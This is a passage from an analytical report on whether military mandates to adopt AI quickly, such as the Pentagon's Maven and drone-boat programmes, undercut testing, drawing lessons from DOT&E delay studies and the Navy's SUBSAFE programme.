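| Maven recommended the school as a target | Alleged by people involved in the unpublished review |
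| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Alleged by the same people, and partly a matter of judgement |
| Claude or another language model caused the mistake | No public evidence, although investigators considered AI models among the possible causes |
| Software ordered the attack without a human decision | No evidence, and officials say that people decided |

The out-of-date record is the best-supported cause, and such records can lead to harm without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers chose the wrong building and databases failed to show that the embassy had moved there. An official told Egypt Independent that the failures behind the Minab strike went back years and involved several layers.

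If the allegations about Maven are true, AI still made the old error more dangerous. Suppose the records are wrong for 10 of 1,000 sites, and the software caused none of these errors. Reviewers with time to study recent images might catch nine of the ten, so one wrong place would be attacked. Reviewers who have a few minutes and trust the list might catch only five, so five wrong places would be attacked.

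Stanley argues for combining people and machines because each can check the other's mistakes. That works only if they have different information. An officer who checks Maven's recommendation against the same outdated database Maven used will find that the two match, much as Newport's depth recorder matched the faulty depth sensor in its torpedo. Testing how well Maven recognises objects would not have revealed this problem. A better test would be to plant outdated records in an exercise and count how many the staff catch.

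Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. It still cannot correct the official databases itself. The changes came within seven months, much faster than the Navy fixed its torpedoes, which supports the argument that software can improve quickly in use. But they came after at least 157 deaths. So many changes to a targeting system also call for substantial regression testing, and the Pentagon has released no information about any.

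Little of this ties the strike to Hegseth's January mandate. Maven and Claude were in use before it, and the target record had been wrong for about a decade. The hurry that Bloomberg's sources described came from the pace of the war. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* notes that analysts counted the January strategy as the Pentagon's third attempt to accelerate AI in four years. That longer push for speed may have encouraged staff to trust Maven, but nobody has published evidence that it did. The strike's link to the technology is better supported, but it rests on anonymous accounts of a document that the public cannot read.

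### The Navy's drone boats

An earlier American programme shows a closer match between a deadline and a failure. In August 2023 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, an adoption mandate in the strict sense, which called for fielding thousands of cheap drones within 18 to 24 months. The drones included small uncrewed boats for the Navy.

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents in the Navy's drone boat trials. In one, off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, another drone boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. In the other, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the sea, but survived. A person familiar with the trials told Reuters that the causes were software failures and human error, including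 poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software meant to control them. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described another trial, held off California that May. More than a dozen boats running software from the defence company Anduril rejected their instructions and stopped in the water, which could have endangered other vessels. Sailors warned in a report of a risk to life. Anduril said such problems are normal in development.

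Anduril has a point, because sailors found and recorded these faults in trials, and nobody died. A trial programme that never produced a failure would be more worrying. But the boats had to work with other companies' software, and Wayne Meyer's engineers looked for integration faults of this kind on land before Aegis went to sea.

The evidence links these failures to the technology, particularly the connections between boats and software. The deadline may have contributed by leaving less time for tests on land or with a few boats, but no public investigation has shown that officials dropped such tests to meet it. By August 2025, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones rather than the thousands planned.

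Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon has since set more dates. On 30 November 2026, officials set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the new command to be ready for initial operations. The milestones Vincent lists concern the command's leader, legal powers and staff, and none is a test. One is an instruction to the services about career fields in robotics, the sort of step that Stephen Rosen thought made change endure.

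### The demonstrations due in July 2026

Hegseth's memorandum gave the leaders of its seven pace-setting projects six months, until July, to show users a first result. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status.

Their claim is hard to confirm. They cite no official or document for it, and it fits some projects better than others. GenAI.mil was already in use when Hegseth signed the memorandum. The Pentagon announced Agent Network in June, a month before the deadline, although an announcement does not show that a product works. The memorandum asked for demonstrations to users, so project leaders could have held other demonstrations in private.

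The public record supports only the conclusion that the Pentagon had not shown outsiders working results from all seven projects, so it is impossible to say how many met the deadline. A missed deadline would not prove that the technology was bad, since a project leader may have waited for a test to finish, which is sometimes the right decision. Without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell a delay for safety from one caused by a broken prototype or a late contract.

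### Israel's reported check of a targeting system

Israel is the only country for which journalists have reported a specific accuracy check before a force put an AI targeting system into wide use. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, used interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to describe Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. The officers said that about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand. They found that about 90% were right, and the army approved the system for general use.

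The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. The sample was large enough for a fair estimate. If it had 30 errors in 300 cases, for example, the true error rate would probably be between 7% and 14%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,200 people.

A larger sample would not have solved the main problems. Staff presumably judged each case against other intelligence, so a wrong choice could count as right if that intelligence contained the same mistake. Some officers also told Abraham that the army changed the score at which a person became a target. Lowering that score adds people the system rated as less likely targets, so an accuracy figure for the old list does not apply to the new one. These officers said the human check took about 20 seconds, often only to confirm that the target was a man.

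The Israeli army denies the central claim, that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It says the system in question is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The sample check has not appeared in any official document, and outsiders cannot test either account.

According to the officers, the army tested the technology, found that about one in ten of its choices was wrong, and decided that this was acceptable. If they are right, a lack of testing was not the problem, because commanders knew the technology made these errors when they decided to act on its choices. The officers described strong pressure to produce more targets, but not an order to adopt AI by a certain date, so the case is evidence about pressure in war, not about an adoption mandate.

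### NATO and the United Kingdom

NATO's members agreed to a Rapid Adoption Action Plan at their summit in The Hague in June 2025. The plan aims to bring new technology into service within 24 months at most, and it calls for governments to accept more risk in buying. It also includes shared ranges where companies and forces can test products. The Pentagon allows 30 days for a new AI model, but NATO's longer deadline covers buying and integrating a whole product.

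NATO can move faster than its plan requires. In March 2025 it bought its own version of Maven, six months after setting out what it needed, and expected to start using it within about 30 days. It has not published accuracy figures for the system. No public evidence links a failure to the plan or to NATO's Maven, but the plan's first 24 months run until June 2027, and a fault in a headquarters tool might never become public.

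The British Ministry of Defence wrote its AI safety rules before its latest push for speed. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), a directive from November 2024, requires teams to assess an AI system's risks throughout its life and refer riskier projects to more senior officials. Each main part of the ministry must also have a named senior officer responsible for AI. Seven months later, the government's Strategic Defence Review called for a "digital targeting web" linking sensors and weapons by 2027. It also proposed signing contracts for major equipment within two years, upgrades within one year, and some commercial technology within three months.

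These aims can fit together if officials apply the strict rules to targeting and lighter ones to office software. But JSP 936 is the ministry's own policy, so the ministry can relax it without asking Parliament, much as the Pentagon's board can waive non-statutory requirements. The review set deadlines for adoption, while JSP 936 leaves each team to judge how much evidence of reliability is enough. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that as AI tools spread through ordinary office systems as well as weapons, forces may come to treat them as normal and give up human consideration for speed. This resembles Diane Vaughan's account of how people get used to risk, but RUSI presents it as a danger to watch for. There is no published British failure to blame on the deadlines or the technology, and the targeting web is not due until next year.

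### China

China's leaders have pushed for military AI but have not publicly set a deadline for any particular system. The country's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, in which AI plays a central part. In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. The armed forces also have a broad modernisation goal for 2027, the centenary of their founding.

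Many officers have published their concerns about military AI despite such pressure. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), CSET researcher Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles from 2017 to 2022. The writers, who included officers and defence researchers, worried that China lacked good military data, reliable networks and sensors, and adequate methods for testing AI. Some feared that an enemy could deceive the systems, or that commanders would not understand them well enough to trust them.

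These articles show that people could express general doubts in print, which is safer than objecting to a project that a named general supports. Some of the writers may also have wanted money for their own research on data or testing. The articles predate most of today's language models, so their technical complaints may be partly out of date. The shortage of combat data probably persists, because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

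No failure of a Chinese military AI system is public, so this evidence cannot tie one to China's political drive to adopt AI or to its technology. China's armed forces disclose far less than the Pentagon, which published no error rate for 13,000 targets. A Chinese targeting system could contain an outdated record like the one that marked the Minab school as a base, and Chinese commanders and people abroad might not find out before a war.

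## Can a force move quickly and still test well?

Troops sometimes die while useful equipment waits for approval, as Americans in Iraq did before the MRAP truck became a priority. Officials rarely have to account for such delays.

Hegseth has tried to change this for weapons that stop drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a memorandum of 5 November that requires senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force. Officials who have to write down the risk of waiting are less likely to ignore it. But the task force would get a fairer picture if officials also had to report approved weapons that failed or hurt someone.

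Rivals also keep working while a force tests. Suppose engineers have a drone radio that the enemy will learn to jam in 12 weeks. An eight-week test uses up two-thirds of the radio's useful life, while a one-week test uses up a twelfth. In an active war, the enemy is usually changing its jammers even before it encounters the radio. If it starts work on a jammer only after encountering the radio in battle, a long test delays the benefit without shortening it.

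### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine is the best recent example of a force that learned quickly from use. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, hundreds of Ukrainian companies and volunteer workshops began building small drones. The most common attack drone, called a first-person-view (FPV) drone, carries an explosive and sends live video to its pilot's goggles. Each one costs a few hundred dollars, and Ukraine made more than a million of them in 2024.

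Ukrainian pilots often dealt directly with their drones' manufacturers, who could change software or a radio frequency within days and a design within weeks. In 2024 Ukraine also began awarding units points for hits proven on video. Units could later exchange the points for equipment, so manufacturers whose drones hit their targets got more orders. Proven hits are a better measure than the usage figures in Hegseth's AI memorandum because they are results, although nobody earned points for reporting a drone that failed.

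Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the think tank RUSI, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian jamming. In early 2025 they estimated that 60% to 80% of FPV drones did not reach their targets, but that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Ukraine could tolerate such a high failure rate because the drones were cheap. If a drone costs $500 and 70% of them fail, each one that arrives has cost about $1,700, while a tank costs millions.

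Trials in the United States had not shown which drones would work in Ukraine. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that small American drones, including some from the California company Skydio, had done badly there because of Russian jamming. Skydio's chief executive acknowledged that American drones had a poor reputation in Ukraine, and the company sent staff there repeatedly while it developed its next model. Testers in the United States can seldom jam signals so heavily, because doing so would disrupt civilian phones and aircraft. Russia also adapted, and by late 2024 its troops were flying drones controlled through long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect. Ukraine had to produce its own fibre-optic drones.

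Ukraine's defence ministry shortened the approval procedure for new drones but kept it, and pilots still checked drones before flying them. This method is much like the way the US Navy built Aegis, in small steps with prompt results, except that much of Ukraine's testing took place in combat.

An American drone programme could copy a lot of this, but several of the conditions are missing when the Pentagon adopts an AI model. A failed drone seldom hurts anyone on its own side, although it may endanger soldiers who were counting on it. The pilot also sees a miss at once, whereas a supply officer may not notice a wrong fuel estimate for days. Ukraine's pilots flew so many missions against a real enemy that weaknesses soon became obvious, but a peacetime force has no such enemy. Their suppliers were close to the front and easy to replace. When software recommends targets, the people it wrongly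 lists cannot send feedback to the manufacturer.

### Does testing cause delay?

DOT&E has twice studied why programmes run late. In *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* (2011), its director, J. Michael Gilmore, examined 67 major programmes, nearly all of them late. Tests had found performance problems in 56 of them (84%). In eight (12%), problems running the tests, such as an unavailable range, had added to the delay. Only one programme was late purely because of a test, which the Army had to postpone for a year because the unit due to take part had gone overseas.

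A larger study followed in DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report*, covering 115 programmes that were between six months and 15 years late. Running the tests contributed to the delay in 26 cases (23%) and was never the only cause. Defects found in testing contributed in 87 cases (76%), and problems with funding, scheduling or management affected 72.

The office was judging its own work, and it had a lot to gain from the answer. Inside Defense pointed out at the time that the 2014 study could help DOT&E's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. The office also stretched one of its statistical findings. It reported that problems found in operational testing made delays longer, but the p-value was 0.11, which just misses the office's own rough threshold of 0.10. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were really no effect.)

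A more important limit is that both studies measured lateness against a schedule that already included testing. A programme that plans two years of tests and finishes them in two years counts as on time, though the troops have still waited two years. The studies therefore show that tests seldom make a programme miss its dates, but not how much sooner it could deliver with fewer tests, which is what a leader who sets a deadline wants to know. Both studies also looked almost entirely at programmes in trouble, so they cannot show how often testing delays programmes in general.

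In 2011 the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, Ashton Carter, had a separate team investigate complaints that testing added cost and delay. The team found "no significant evidence" that testers typically did so, according to *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011). It had less reason to defend the testers because it worked for the buyers, who might have preferred to blame them. However, the team relied mainly on interviews with senior officials.

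GAO, which audits the Pentagon from outside, examined individual disputes between the services and DOT&E in *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). The services reported significant disputes over 42 of the 454 programmes that DOT&E oversaw. GAO studied ten of the 42 and found that DOT&E's concerns were valid in all ten. But disputes over three programmes, a destroyer, an aircraft carrier and the F-35 fighter, had considerable effects on cost or schedule, or could have. Resolving the disputes over the destroyer and the F-35 added hundreds of millions of dollars in costs. Service officials also complained that DOT&E sometimes wanted more testing than they thought necessary and took too little account of what they could afford.

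Across the 78 programmes that Gilmore reviewed, operational testing averaged 0.65% of total cost. But it can take a large share of the budget in the year it happens, which is usually near the end of a programme, when little money or time is left. This helps explain why managers resent testing even though it adds little to the total cost.

The evidence mostly supports the testers, at least for ships, aircraft and vehicles. When a test finds a defect, the delay comes from fixing it, and if the test had been skipped, engineers would have had to fix it after troops had the weapon. AI models may be different, because a three-week test adds little to a 12-year programme but takes up most of a 30-day deadline.

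Even for AI, testing may not be the main cause of delay. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Lieutenant Sean Courtney (2026), a naval officer, reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software to run on their networks. Each service also does its own tests. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force model that predicts engine faults, its testers would not have to read the Air Force's results. The services could save months by accepting each other's evidence where the uses are similar, without dropping any necessary trials.

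### Keeping tests honest under a deadline

Testers can also get more information from each trial. If they record how far each missile lands from its target, rather than only whether it hits, they can cut the number of trials by half or more, according to DOT&E. But better methods do not help if a hurried official can ignore the results or change the pass mark.

Testers therefore need a superior who loses nothing if the date slips, and a budget that the programme manager cannot cut.

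They should also write down the pass mark, and the conditions in which the system must meet it, before the first trial. DOT&E gives the example of a sensor that helps Navy helicopters aim missiles at small boats. The sensor seemed to meet its requirements when analysts averaged all the results, but a more careful analysis showed that it clearly failed them in some conditions. If the pass mark had been only an average, the Navy would have been entitled to accept the sensor.

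Fielding in stages limits the harm from a missed fault. Suppose an AI tool makes a dangerous error once in 500 uses. If a small group uses it 1,000 times, it will make two such errors on average, with an 86% chance of at least one. If the whole force uses it 100,000 times a day, it will make about 200 on the first day. The small trial is much safer, as long as someone checks the answers and the force waits for the findings before expanding the tool's use.

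Officials will sometimes have good reason to waive a test. If they record the waiver and give it an end date, somebody has to justify extending it. An office that grants ten permanent waivers a month has 120 in force after a year. If each waiver instead lasts three months and officials renew half of those that expire, the number levels off at about 60. An end date is useless if officials renew waivers automatically, so each renewal should require evidence of what has happened since the waiver was granted or last renewed.

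Finally, someone other than the programme manager needs the power to stop a system from entering service or withdraw one already in use. That person must be able to do so without risking their career, or they will wait until they are certain, which may be too late.

### SUBSAFE

The US Navy has used most of these safeguards in its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, for more than 60 years. The programme grew out of a test that was left unfinished in 1962. The submarine USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class that could dive deeper than earlier boats, was in Portsmouth Naval Shipyard for an overhaul, and workers started to check its pipe joints with a new ultrasonic method. Callaghan (1987), in *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities*, writes that they stopped late that year because finishing the checks would have kept the boat out of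 service too long.

The workers had checked 145 of roughly 3,000 joints on a "not-to-delay vessel basis" (Sullivan, 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). Twenty of them, about 14%, were substandard. If those 145 were typical, the whole boat probably had between 270 and 610 bad joints. Even the shortened test had revealed a serious problem, but the *Thresher* went back to sea. It sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board.

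Nobody knows exactly why the *Thresher* sank. The Navy thinks a joint probably burst and the flooding shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the air pipes that the crew needed to empty the ballast tanks and surface. According to Callaghan, the naval writer Norman Polmar believes the boat lost power first. The Navy had never fully tested the boat's system for emptying its ballast tanks. A court of inquiry found that shipyard managers treated specifications as "goals" rather than requirements.

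The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive and created SUBSAFE within two months. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface after a flood, not the sonar or the torpedoes.

Three separate offices share the work of SUBSAFE. A group of engineers sets the technical rules. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule but has to follow those rules. A safety office audits the shipyards, the contractors and the Navy's own headquarters. NASA (2002), which studied SUBSAFE for ideas about spacecraft, found that programme managers could not waive a rule without a formal request to the engineers. The safety office and the managers of new submarines also reported to the head of the Navy by different routes.

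Before a new boat's first sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the engineers and the safety office in the room. Any of them can stop the process over a problem until it is resolved, and the official must hear dissenting opinions. After the trials, there is a second review before the boat may operate without restrictions. The shipyard's designers and managers often go along on the trials, which gives them a personal reason to be careful.

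The evidence consists of signed records for every weld, part and test, including any waivers. If a record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, however well it was done. Once a boat is in service, anyone who opens a certified pipe for repair must then prove that it is sound again, much as software developers run regression tests after changing code. If an inspection is overdue, the Navy can forbid the submarine to dive. NASA summed up the rule as "no certification, no submarine" and thought it made the programme fairly immune to budget pressure.

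The U.S. Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has lost one since, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, with 99 men on board. The *Scorpion* had no SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan told Congress that the programme probably would not have saved it. The Navy says it has never lost a certified submarine.

At the old rate, about 20 more submarines would have sunk by now. SUBSAFE does not explain all of that difference, because the earlier figure includes primitive boats from the First World War, and after 1963 the Navy also improved crew training and found ways to restart a reactor faster. But such a long record without a loss is hard to explain by luck, and SUBSAFE's rules directly address the faults that investigators found on the *Thresher*.

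The programme has had problems with complacency. In the mid-1980s auditors found defects in certified work, and a senior review concluded that people were again starting to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The inquiry had criticised Portsmouth for the same attitude more than 20 years earlier. Diane Vaughan's theory predicts such complacency after a long run without accidents. The Navy noticed in time, partly because it had set up an independent audit office in 1985. It has since required staff to attend yearly training, where they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

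There is no published total cost for SUBSAFE. In the 1960s the Navy had to keep submarines in shipyards for long inspections and alterations, which left fewer at sea. Callaghan argues that the safety changes also made each new submarine more expensive, so the Navy could afford fewer of them while the Soviet fleet grew to about three times the size. He warned that in a long war the Navy might regret choosing fewer, safer boats. He compares *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, at about $100 million with the planned *Seawolf* class at about $1 billion each, but this is weak evidence of the cost of safety because prices had roughly quadrupled in between and the *Seawolf* was far more capable.

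Armed forces could copy SUBSAFE's narrow scope most easily. An AI version might cover only functions that help decide whom or what to attack, and leave uses such as writing letters and scheduling to lighter checks. The rest is harder to copy. A sound weld stays sound until it wears out or someone disturbs it, but when a new AI model replaces an old one, much of the evidence about the old model may not apply. The Navy also had time to revise its rules, which it changed 37 times in 11 years before putting them into a manual. NASA finished its first report on SUBSAFE in December 2002, and the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart six weeks later, before the agency could do much with what it had learned.

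### What Congress and the Pentagon have proposed

Three recent measures would add checks on military AI, but only one is law. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which Courtney describes, took effect in December 2025. The second measure, reported by the Arms Control Association, is a draft of the 2027 act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026. The third is a Pentagon instruction on software, summarised in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). The table compares the safeguards that these accounts describe.

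| | 2026 defence act | Senate draft for 2027 | Software instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Law since 18 December 2025 | Committee draft; binding only if both houses pass it and it becomes law | Pentagon policy, in force since 8 September 2026 |
| Independent testers | A joint Pentagon team to assess AI models | DOT&E | None described |
| Pass criteria set beforehand | Standards due by June 2027 | Test criteria written into law | Each part of the Pentagon sets its own |
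| Use in stages | Separate "sandboxes" for trying out AI | None described | Benchmarks before deployment, monitoring after it |
| Waivers that expire | None described | None described | None described |
| Authority to stop | None described | Operators must be able to stop a weapon | A person must approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions |

The 2026 act orders the Pentagon to produce AI standards but does not contain them. The Pentagon had until June 2026 to set up the assessment team and write a policy on AI security. The team's framework, with performance standards and test procedures, is due a year later. Courtney points out that this is too late for the seven "pace-setting projects" in Hegseth's memorandum, which are already under way.

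The Senate draft goes further on weapons by requiring DOT&E to ensure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapons would have to record how they chose their targets, which would help investigators after a mistake. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record could fill the gap in the mishap rules, but only if operators have the time and a reason to report.

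The software instruction is the only one of the three that already sets detailed rules for daily work. Programmers must treat code written by AI as "unverified input" and put it through the same reviews and security tests as any other code. They remain responsible for it and must record which models they used. These rules are sensible, but they require enough reviewers. Suppose AI tools produce 30,000 lines of safety-critical changes a week and a person can carefully read 300 lines an hour. Reading them all would take 100 hours a week, the work of two and a half full-time reviewers. An office with one reviewer would have to slow down, hire more staff or let that person skim.

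The instruction is also non-statutory, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could probably waive parts of it, but not parts of the 2026 act. Adding an end date to each waiver would be a small change, and the board could still remove useless rules.

Courtney proposes a faster system that matches the test to the risk. A joint board would use automated checks to clear low-risk tools, such as chatbots and document summarisers, within 72 hours. Tools that help with logistics or intelligence would get a 15-day review if another service had already approved them. Weapons and targeting systems would go through the full test process. The two shorter reviews fit easily within 30 days and would leave more time and staff for the full tests.

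The plan's weak point is the choice of category. Even a program that summarises documents, which seems harmless, could have terrible results if it omits something from an intelligence report for officers who choose targets. An office with a deadline has a reason to choose the lowest category it can defend, so somebody outside the office should choose instead. Courtney would also take the board's powers away if it missed its own deadlines during its first 18 months. This would keep the board working quickly, but the plan has no matching penalty for approving a faulty model. The plan is one officer's suggestion and has no official standing.

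All these schemes need testers. In June 2026 GAO raised questions about DOT&E for Congress to consider, but they have no legal force unless lawmakers act. One is whether the director has enough authority to decide how many staff and senior leaders the office needs. Another is whether the Pentagon should build its own store of test data instead of relying on a contractor's, and give DOT&E more secure rooms for classified work. The loss of access to data after the 2025 cuts shows why the store matters.

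The Senate draft would give DOT&E more work, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The request comes despite the Secretary's new legal duty to ask for enough money. Congress can reject the cut when it sets the budget. If it accepts the cut and also passes the new duties, DOT&E will have to approve autonomous weapons on less evidence or delay them while it finds people to test them.
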